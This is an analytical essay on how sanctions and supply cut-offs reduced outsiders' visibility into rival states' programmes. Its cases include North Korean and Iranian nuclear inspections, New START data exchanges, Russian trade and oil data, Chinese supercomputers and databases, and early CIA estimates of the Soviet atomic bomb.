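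In October 2002 American diplomats told North Korean officials that they knew about a secret enrichment programme. The Americans reported that the officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied doing so. On 14 November the consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil suspended shipments from December onwards. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon, citing the loss of the oil. Later that month it broke the inspectors' seals and disabled their cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December, 47 days after the decision to suspend the oil. In January North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

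The timing and North Korea's own explanation both suggest that the cut-off caused the expulsion, and later events strengthen the case. In February 2007, North Korea agreed to shut Yongbyon and readmit inspectors in return for a first 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It waited until it had recovered about $25 million frozen in a bank in Macau, and the inspectors arrived that July. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch, so access didn't depend only on supply. North Korea also feared an American attack in 2002, and might have found another reason to restart Yongbyon.

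How well outsiders could estimate the programme afterwards depended on the material. They could estimate plutonium fairly well because inspectors had counted the rods before leaving. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for perhaps five or six bombs, and the main uncertainty was whether North Korea had extracted it. North Korea claimed in 2003 that it had. In January 2004 it showed an empty storage pond to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. In 2008 it declared about 38 kilograms of separated plutonium, near the middle of outside analysts' estimates.

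American intelligence agencies did much worse with enrichment, becoming less sure of the programme as it got closer to a working plant. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, possibly by the middle of the decade. By 2007 the agencies had only moderate confidence that a large-scale effort still existed. In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a building at Yongbyon containing what his hosts said were 2,000 working centrifuges. Hecker calculated that a plant of that size could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea reconfigured it.

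Hecker's hosts told him that they had begun installing the plant in April 2009, the month the inspectors left. He doubted that anyone could build it so fast without practising elsewhere first. The expulsion probably explains why North Korea felt free to put the plant at Yongbyon, but inspectors had never seen the earlier work and wouldn't have seen it if they had stayed. In 2018 a South Korean minister told parliament that estimates of the North's arsenal ranged from 20 to 60 bombs. Much of that range exists because outsiders don't know how much uranium the North has enriched.

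### Iran under sanctions, 2018 to June 2025

Iran is a better test of what sanctions alone do, because American sanctions returned seven years before the first airstrikes. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67% and its stock to about 200 kilograms of uranium, and other countries lifted sanctions. Iran also accepted far more inspection than the NPT requires. The IAEA could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, track uranium from the mine onwards, and visit undeclared sites under an agreement called the Additional Protocol.

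President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran kept its commitments for another year, began abandoning them step by step on 8 May 2019, and stopped honouring them altogether on 23 February 2021. For nearly two years, Iran exceeded the limits while inspectors watched and reported it. This makes sense for a country trying to win back sanctions relief, because its enrichment puts pressure on other governments only if they can see it.

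Iran explicitly tied its February 2021 break with inspections to sanctions. In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, its parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came within about two months. No relief came, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the IAEA's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if sanctions ended. The agency soon struggled to service the equipment. Crisis Group quotes the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, telling the agency's board that his confidence in continuity of knowledge "had been declining over time". In June 2022, after the board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras.

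The IAEA's 2025 report gives the date on which inspectors last verified each part of Iran's nuclear programme. The dates show fairly clearly whether verification of each part ended before the attacks of June 2025 or when they happened.

| What the IAEA monitored | Last verified | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | Dispute over sanctions |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | Dispute over sanctions |
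| Heavy water production | February 2021 | Dispute over sanctions |
| Enrichment levels, by online monitor | June 2022 | Iran's response to the board's criticism |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 | Military attack |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | 27 May to 11 June 2025 | Military attack |

Sanctions thus left the IAEA unable to see how many centrifuges Iran was making, and the agency says it will never be able to fill that gap. It could still count Iran's uranium, because ordinary NPT inspections of the enrichment plants continued. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) used the agency's quarterly figures to work out how Iran's capacity to make weapon-grade uranium had grown since August.

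The IAEA's count of Iran's enriched uranium stayed precise until inspections ended. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, so less than 2% was an estimate. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60% is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

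### Iran after the attacks

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting on the first day and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The agency has had no count of the enriched uranium since, and still reports the figures for 13 June 2025. Radio Farda, a US-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported in September 2026 that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60% uranium survived, in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz. That would be enough for about five bombs, or ten if all the 60% uranium survived.

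Satellite images have made up for only a little of the lost access. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium. The agency also saw activity at the bombed Natanz and Fordow plants, but could not confirm "the nature and the purpose of the activities" without going there, as WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported.

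The attacks also made the earlier loss of monitoring matter more. Before June 2025 the IAEA knew that Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed in its declared plants, so it could roughly estimate how fast Iran could enrich uranium. With those plants destroyed or badly damaged, Iran's ability to resume enrichment depends heavily on the centrifuges and parts it had in storage, which nobody outside Iran has been able to count since 2021.

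The two kinds of loss combined at a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places the plant inside the tunnel complex. Until February 2021 Iran had followed a rule that requires a country to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Iran then went back to an older rule, which normally requires notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrives, although the IAEA insists that the newer rule still binds it. Had Iran kept to the newer rule,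 inspectors would probably have learned of the plant earlier and might have visited it before the war.

Inspectors regained some access more than once. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and by November the IAEA (2025) had reported visits to many of the undamaged sites. But UN sanctions had returned at the end of September, and on 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement that day. Its foreign minister blamed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, though Iran had already called the agreement void and had done nothing to carry it out. Inspections of undamaged sites continued until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

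In June 2026 inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum setting out terms to end the war. According to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), Grossi said inspections would go ahead. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* added that Iran meant to keep key sites closed until a final agreement, which has not been reached. Iran says the United States resumed its attacks about three weeks after the signing, then added sanctions and a naval blockade.

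On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, as Xinhua reported in *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The previous referral, in February 2006, had ended an earlier period in which Iran voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol. This time inspectors had little access left to lose. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported on 19 November that they had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

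In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, calls the lost continuity of knowledge "a direct consequence of the unlawful war" and argues that Iran cannot safely admit anyone. The war mostly explains the loss for the uranium, but inspectors had lost sight of the centrifuges more than four years before it started. The safety argument is also weaker than it sounds. According to the IAEA, the 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities untouched, yet by June 2026 Iran was admitting inspectors only to Bushehr, where a strike that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States acknowledge the safety concerns but cite the agency's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now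 prevents inspections.

Iran also made a stronger argument to IAEA members in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). It said inspection data could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan further strikes. It pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why states refuse inspectors fits this case almost exactly. Iran has an obvious reason to hide whatever uranium survived, whether or not it intends to build a bomb, and sanctions relief would not remove that reason.

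### New START and the inspectors' travel

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia exchanged information about their nuclear forces, and neither side supplied the other with resources in return. From 2011 the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and check how many warheads it carried. Satellites can't do this because a cover at the missile's tip hides the warheads.

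Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused and blamed Western sanctions. It complained that visa restrictions and closed airspace kept its inspectors from reaching the United States while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The US government replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections.

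Russia's complaint about travel had some basis, since European governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after the invasion of Ukraine. But if travel had been the main problem, Russia would have had good reason to negotiate over flight routes and visas. Instead, it postponed a meeting on inspections due to start in Cairo in November 2022. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he gave broader reasons, including Western help for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Sanctions seem to have given Russia an opportunity to make a decision it would probably have made anyway because of the war.

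The suspension stopped several exchanges of data as well as the inspections. Twice a year, each side had sent the other a database giving the number, type and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Between those exchanges, each notified the other when it moved or scrapped one, and the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 of these notifications by early 2023. They had also shared telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Russia stopped providing all of this, and the United States withheld its own data in response over the following months. Russia kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement and said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

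American estimates got worse slowly, because satellites could still count silos, submarines and bombers, and Russia needed time to change what they carried. In its last data exchange, for September 2022, Russia had declared 1,549 deployed warheads. The State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the treaty's limit throughout 2023, and a year later it judged that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. An excess that small matters little militarily, but the uncertainty grows with each year without inspections, because Russia could be adding warheads to missiles that look the same from above. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, along with its ban on hiding weapons from the other side's satellites.

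### The reply that the access was already failing

Many people who favoured cutting off North Korea and Iran would say there was little visibility to lose. North Korea acquired centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, probably in the late 1990s, while it was receiving oil and inspectors were at Yongbyon. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors before 1991. In Iran, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes undeclared nuclear work at four sites, and the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first attack. On this view, a country that intends to cheat will show inspectors its declared plants and do the important work elsewhere, so the supplier is providing resources in return for reassurance it shouldn't believe.

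This is a good argument about hidden plants, but it doesn't show that the inspections were worthless. The work at the four Iranian sites dated mostly from decades earlier, and the Arms Control Association notes that the IAEA found no evidence of a current illicit programme. Inspectors also did some of the detecting themselves. They took samples at three of those sites in 2019 and 2020, and the two visits in 2020 relied on the Additional Protocol that Iran abandoned in 2021. In North Korea, the IAEA's measurements in 1992 first showed that the plutonium declaration was probably false.

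Inspectors who count a country's declared nuclear material also limit its hidden work. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and a country whose known stock is under seal has to get it somewhere else. Counting helps less when the country has its own mines, as North Korea and Iran do, unless inspectors can also track the ore. Inspectors could do this in Iran until February 2021.

North Korea is the clearest example of how cutting off supplies can reduce visibility. The United States spent roughly $400 million on the fuel oil over eight years, and in return it knew that 8,000 fuel rods were still in their cans. Within weeks of stopping the oil, it lost sight of the rods, and within a few years North Korea had turned them into bomb material. The suspension also gave the United States no better view of the enrichment programme. American officials had a serious reason for stopping, because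 continuing to pay a government they had caught cheating would have encouraged others to cheat. But judged only by what the United States could see, the suspension was probably a mistake.

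## Trade and research that left public records after sanctions

Outsiders learned much of what they knew about Russia's economy and China's computers from customs tables, company registers and scientific papers rather than from inspectors. The two countries published this material for their own reasons and could stop without breaking a treaty. Both withheld much of it after the United States and its allies restricted trade with them. It is harder to show that the restrictions caused this, because Russia was also at war and China was also tightening its data laws.

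### Russian customs data

Russia's customs service stopped publishing import and export figures in April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its head, Vladimir Bulavin, called this temporary and said it would prevent "incorrect estimates, speculation and discrepancies in imports", The Moscow Times (2022) reported. The central bank dropped its monthly report on trade in goods. It also stopped disclosing which assets made up its reserves, and the government let companies withhold their data until the end of the year, according to Carnegie Endowment (2022).

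Analysts could rebuild much of the trade data because a sale across a border should appear in both the seller's export figures and the buyer's import figures. If Russia hides its imports, an analyst can add up what other countries report selling to it. Economists call these figures mirror data. *Russian foreign trade tracker* (2022), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, combines the records of 38 countries that accounted for 80% of Russia's trade.

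These figures revealed a slump in Russian imports that the blackout had hidden for about two months. The slump contributed to Russia's largest ever current-account surplus, in the second quarter of 2022, which looked like a sign that sanctions were failing. Bruegel's *Russia's huge trade surplus is not a sign of economic strength* used mirror data to show that slightly more than half of the increase in the trade surplus came from collapsing imports. BOFIT's *Russian imports plunge; value of exports remains high* (2022), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, found in June that even China and Vietnam, which had imposed no sanctions, were selling Russia less.

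Mirror data work less well when trade moves to countries that report late or not at all. CEIC, a data company, found 43 countries that published promptly, and in 2021 they had supplied 71% of Russia's imports. Suppose Russia imported 100 units before sanctions, 71 of them from these countries. Sanctions then halve these countries' sales to Russia to 35.5 units, while other countries' sales rise by half, from 29 to 43.5. Russia now imports 79 units, but an analyst who assumes that the reporting countries still supply 71% will estimate 50.

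Re-exports cause a similar problem. If a German company sells a machine tool to a dealer in Kazakhstan, Germany records an export to Kazakhstan. If the dealer then sells the machine to Russia, that sale appears in the mirror data only if Kazakhstan records it. Bruegel includes Kazakhstan's figures but not those of Kyrgyzstan, Armenia or the United Arab Emirates. Since sanctioned goods are the most likely to be re-exported, mirror data measure Russia's total imports better than its imports of the goods that other governments most want to deny it.

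For those goods, investigators have used a database of Russian customs records. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that the codes for a set of sanctioned products vanished from it together at the end of 2024. It showed no imports of them in early 2025, although companies that specialised in a single one of these products were still active. Russia imported more than $5.7 billion in sanctioned goods in the first three months of that year. The Insider concluded that someone had deliberately altered the records.

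The deletions are fairly good evidence that Russia hides data because of sanctions, since all the products on The Insider's list were under EU or US restrictions. The blackout of 2022 has other plausible explanations. Governments at war often keep economic figures secret. *Russia's Data Warfare* (FREE Policy Briefs, April 2023) noted that the Russian statistics office still had no budget spending figures for 2022, which would be of limited use to anyone enforcing a trade ban. The economist Janis Kluge told The Moscow Times (2023) that avoiding "disconcerting headlines" was one motive. The customs service resumed publishing some monthly figures in March 2023, once it was clear that the economy hadn't collapsed, which fits his explanation. A month later, *Russia's Data Warfare* found that detailed figures by trading partner and product were still missing.

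### Oil tankers and the price cap

The Bell's *Data blackout* reports that the Russian newspaper Kommersant called the Energy Ministry's decision to withhold oil data "ridiculous", because Argus, Platts and Bloomberg collect their own. That criticism was mostly right about how much oil Russia sells, but outsiders know less about what buyers pay for it.

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. They wanted it to stay on the world market, because Russia produced 11 to 13% of the world's oil, according to the Polish research institute PISM. So they let their shipowners and insurers keep serving Russian cargoes bound for other countries, as long as the oil sold at or below a price cap, initially $60 a barrel. An insurer rarely sees the sales contract, so the rules allowed it to rely on an attestation, a signed statement that the price complied.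 Russia could keep using Western ships and insurance, and the governments that set the cap could demand a record of the price.

The record is easy to falsify. S&P Global, which publishes energy prices, notes that Russian sellers often charge a single price for oil, freight and insurance. Suppose a buyer pays $70 a barrel on delivery and shipping really costs $7. The oil itself cost $63, which is above the original cap. If the paperwork lists shipping as $12, the declared oil price is $58 and the cargo appears to comply.

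Russia also moved much of its oil out of the system. By PISM's count, it now uses about 700 ageing tankers, known as the shadow fleet, many with owners who are hard to identify and insurers outside the established Western clubs. S&P Global measures how much Russian crude still travels on G7-linked tankers, meaning those owned or operated by a company in a G7 or allied country, flagged in one, or insured by Western clubs. *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* (Lin, 2026) put their share in March 2026 at 20.3% of 3.4 million barrels a day, the lowest share in ten months. That left about 2.7 million barrels a day on ships with no Western owner, operator, flag or insurer.

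The share changes with the oil price. It was 23% in January, and Lin reported that by July it was the highest in a year. Higher prices in March had pushed Urals, Russia's main export blend, above the cap, so Western-linked ships had to turn down cargoes. In early July Urals fell below both the EU and US caps, and Greek companies shipped more Russian crude that month than in any month for three years. This is strong evidence that the cap drives ships in and out of the visible trade, though Lin found that in January owners were also leaving for better-paid work elsewhere. The coalition therefore has the fewest price records when oil is expensive, which is when Russia stands to earn the most per barrel.

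Ship tracking has recovered most of the information about export volumes. International rules require large ships to broadcast their identity and position by radio, and satellites pick up the signals. Some crews switch off the transmitter or fake the position, but analysts can often find the ship again in satellite photographs or at its next port. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish think tank, publishes monthly figures for individual ports. Its *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden and Levi, 2026) found that crude loadings rose 68% at Novorossiysk on the Black Sea and fell about 10% at two Baltic ports.

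Analysts can also track ships that fly false flags. A tanker's flag shows which country has registered it and is responsible for its safety. CREA's *January 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) found that nine falsely flagged tankers carried about 770,000 tonnes of Russian oil, worth €268 million, through the Danish Straits that month. The same report traced a fall in India's purchases of Russian crude to a complete pause at one refinery, Jamnagar. Some tankers have since switched openly to the Russian flag, though *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that this trend slowed after January.

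Revenue is less certain, because an analyst who can follow a tanker still has to estimate the price of its cargo. An error of $5 a barrel on March's exports would change the estimate by $17 million a day. CREA's revisions seem fairly small. Wickenden and Levi (2026), in *May 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, put Russia's earnings from all fossil fuels at €726 million a day. The next report described June's €734 million as a fall of 1%, so CREA must have raised its May estimate by about 2%. Small revisions don't rule out a larger error in the price assumptions, which would affect every month's estimate in the same direction.

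Even so, outsiders can judge the sanctions reasonably well. Russia exported 6% more crude in the fourth year of the war than before the invasion, but earned less from oil because it had to offer discounts, according to CREA findings reported in *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). CREA considers the price cap too easy to evade and wants a complete ban on Western shipping services for Russian oil, which the EU was planning in February 2026. A ban would end the remaining attestations, but these cover a minority of cargoes and aren't very trustworthy, so probably little information would be lost.

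### Chinese supercomputers

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year. Operators enter voluntarily by submitting their machine's result on Linpack, a standard test that times it on a huge set of equations. China had 226 systems on the list in June 2020, the most of any country. In November 2026 it had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

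Over the same years, the United States was putting China's supercomputer builders on its Entity List. It added the company Sugon and four other organisations in June 2019. In April 2021 it added seven more, including the chip designer Phytium and the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021).

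Later that year outsiders learned that China had probably built the first two exascale computers, machines that can do at least a billion billion operations a second (one exaflop). In October The Next Platform, a trade publication, cited an anonymous source in reporting that engineers had run the Linpack benchmark in March on a new Sunway machine in Wuxi and on another system, Tianhe-3. The Sunway had reportedly sustained 1.05 exaflops. Neither result appeared on the TOP500 list.

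In November, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) confirmed much of this. The paper described a simulation of a quantum computer that ran on the Sunway, and the work was a contender for the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award for scientific computing. To explain why the simulation was so fast, the researchers had to describe the hardware. They used 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, about 42 million cores in all, and gave the peak speed of a third of a processor as 4.7 trillion operations a second. From these figures, an outsider could calculate a peak speed of about 1.5 exaflops.

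The paper was still a poor substitute for a TOP500 entry. The simulation reached 1.2 exaflops using 32-bit numbers, but Linpack requires 64-bit ones, which many machines process more slowly. The authors also chose a problem that suited the machine. A prize paper describes only the system its authors used, while the TOP500 once listed more than 200 Chinese systems at a time.

Several people with some knowledge of the matter attribute China's silence about its supercomputers to US restrictions. Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500 list of supercomputers, has said that Chinese colleagues told him they weren't permitted to submit results. In Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated that taking first place might provoke Washington into restricting more technology. A Chinese scientist told the South China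 Morning Post in 2022 that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of trade frictions. That article, *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, also quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, warning that companies that did well on the list might end up on the US blacklist.

They had some reason to worry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which explained the listings, noted that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged" military users of its computers.

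The dates suggest that China was trying more to avoid new restrictions than to retaliate for old ones. According to the South China Morning Post's *China 'has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry'*, officials withheld a new Sugon machine in 2019, before the United States listed the company, because they didn't want to worsen the trade dispute. The Sunway and Tianhe-3 tests came a month before the listings of April 2021. That April, The Next Platform heard from someone at a Chinese facility who was unhappy that the work would go unrecognised. It concluded that the decision to keep quiet "was made early, if not in advance".

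Other reasons may partly explain China's missing entries. People who spoke to The Next Platform suspected that China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine then due on the list. That might explain the missing entries in 2021, but not those in later years. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, links the drop in Chinese entries after 2023 partly to the US blacklisting of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, and to the chip controls, so some of the missing machines may never have been built. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most of the large American cloud companies don't enter their AI supercomputers either. The evidence that fear of sanctions kept China's best machines off the list is fairly strong, but that fear explains less of the fall from 226 Chinese systems to 18.

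In June 2026 China submitted a leading system again. LineShine, at the Shenzhen centre, entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops, about a fifth more than the best American machine. Its designers told Dongarra they had built it without government money and so felt free to submit it, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. They also risked less than most by entering, since their centre had been on the Entity List for five years and the processor was a Chinese design. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless.

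The disclosure was selective. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) details the machine's memory, network and power use, but not who made the processor or by what process. American officials would need those facts to tighten the controls. LineShine kept first place in November, and TOP500 (2026) noted that "No other big system from China was reported". If LineShine could be made public because it lacked government money, the state-funded machines are probably still being kept secret.

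The missing entries matter less for measuring China's AI compute than the attention they get suggests. LineShine's peak is 40.2 billion billion 8-bit operations a second by Dongarra's figures, or about 20,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute in chips smuggled into China through 2025 is more than 30 times that.

### Chinese business databases

American researchers used to learn a lot about Chinese companies from commercial databases that anyone could search. Qichacha, one such database, provided evidence for reports to the US Congress on China's space programme and for a study of China's defence trade with Russia. In April 2023 it began asking users for a Chinese phone number, which made much of that work hard to check, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Tianyancha, a similar database,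 became inaccessible from abroad. CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers and theses, had told foreign institutions in March that their access would change.

Wind, a financial data company that many foreign investors use, also stopped showing its company registry to clients outside mainland China. Other parts of its service continued as normal, according to Bloomberg's *China restricts overseas access to corporate registry databases* (2023). The registry shows who owns a company, which an investor might want to know before buying shares, or an export control officer before approving a sale.

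That May the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank research had helped prompt China's restrictions on access to its data. ChinaTalk quotes the article, which singles out *Silicon Twist*, a June 2022 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how the Chinese military obtained advanced chips designed by American companies. The United States restricted AI chips four months after the report appeared. Some Chinese officials complained that think tanks were using the country's open data to justify a harder American line, including tighter limits on technology sales. If that complaint explains the restrictions on data, China's openness had helped bring about the American limits, and China responded by making less data available.

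The think tanks' responses don't settle whether the Journal was right about China's motive, and the direct evidence for it still comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources. CSET confirmed that its access to CNKI had changed in March, which shows that the restrictions were real but not why China imposed them. CNAS, another think tank the Journal named, accepted the account in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) and argued that cutting off data would make miscalculation more likely.

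Chinese data law is a serious rival explanation, especially for Wind. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the company told customers at the end of 2022 that it would limit foreign access, after a request from China's internet regulator and new data rules that took effect that September. Those rules predated the chip controls of October 2022. BNN Bloomberg reported that China was also pressuring foreign consultancies and had just widened its counter-espionage law. *Re-assessing the permanency risks of China datasets in 2023*, Yu's survey of Chinese data providers for a company that advises data buyers, describes an industry adapting to regulations that were still taking shape.

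Both explanations could be true, since a regulator with broad new powers may first restrict data that has recently caused embarrassment. The think-tank research probably influenced which databases China restricted, and perhaps how soon. But China had begun controlling data exports before the Journal's account, and it might well have closed some of these databases without *Silicon Twist* or the chip controls.

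## Estimates made behind an embargo: the Soviet atomic bomb and Iraq

Once a rival's records disappear, analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions, which can make the rival look weaker or stronger than it is. American intelligence made both errors in two of its best-documented failures. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb almost four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. In October 2002 American agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they were wrong on all three counts. The United States had spent years trying to keep the necessary materials from both countries, so its analysts also had to judge how well this was working.

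### Cornering the world's uranium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also led the Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American effort to control the world market in uranium ore, partly to supply his own project (Nuclear Museum, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014) and partly to keep the ore from everyone else. Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo. In December, Groves (1945) reported to the committee that oversaw the Trust that its member countries controlled 97% of the output of all countries then mining uranium. He called Russia's resources "far inferior".

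The same letter contained good reasons for caution. The 97% covered only countries that were already producing. Groves also considered large, low-grade deposits that someone might develop in ten years or more if cost didn't matter. The Trust countries had only 35% of these, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. He thought the Soviet Union probably couldn't exploit its ore unless it completely disregarded the expense, which Stalin proved willing to do. Groves also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of only about 100 tons of uranium and thorium.

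Groves's forecasts of how long the Soviets would need to build a bomb got longer during the autumn of 1945. *How Long Until Armageddon?* traces them from a maximum of ten years in September, to between five and 20 in October, to 15 to 20 in November if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. At the 1945 hearings of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, the chairman pressed Groves until he agreed that the last figure was a guess. Groves said that some countries had "a wall around them", and that the true figure might even be 40 or 50 years. When a senator asked about raw materials, Groves declined to answer in public.

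Several physicists who knew less about the uranium monopoly made more accurate forecasts. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer forecasts. He thinks the secrets partly explain this, because Groves knew how much of the world's uranium the Trust controlled and most outside commentators did not.

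Uranium wasn't Groves's only reason. In May and June 1945, he also consulted the companies that had built the American plants (Houghton 2014, in *(W)Archives*). An official at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford, told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. DuPont's president thought they would need at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. The Soviets had spies inside the Manhattan Project and tested a plutonium bomb about four years later. The president's estimate was therefore close to right for a Soviet program helped by espionage, but according to Gordin, Groves seems not to have considered espionage at all.

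### The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld

From 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates and its predecessor were responsible for forecasting the Soviet bomb. Their analysts had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, but the useful ones had stopped appearing, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that they instead used prewar geological surveys to estimate how much uranium the Soviets could mine, and the American experience to estimate how long each step would take.

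In October 1946 the office expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953, and in July 1948 it put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Steury thinks trust in the embargo probably explains much of this change. Washington had restricted exports of equipment useful for processing uranium since April 1946, and a March 1948 report assumed that these controls had left Soviet atomic plants short of equipment.

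Evidence against this view had been coming in since December 1946, when a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans that his factory had begun making pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Chemists can use pure calcium to turn uranium compounds into the metal that fuels a reactor. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. American and British investigators looked for another industry that needed so much pure calcium and found none. In July 1947 a source inside the factory provided papers for three railway wagons of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where captured and recruited German specialists were making uranium metal.

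That much calcium could have produced as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Analysts believed that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. In a June 1947 report, they inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two large reactors, but decided that the country lacked the ore to run them and concluded that the programme was going badly. Henry Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, later called this "hubris". In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, he admits that nobody considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the ore estimate might be too low.

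Even the low ore estimate did not support such a late date. The 514 tons of oxide contained more than 400 tons of uranium, over four times the working stock that Groves had thought an atomic project needed. Having so little ore might limit how many bombs the Soviets could build, but it would not obviously delay the first one.

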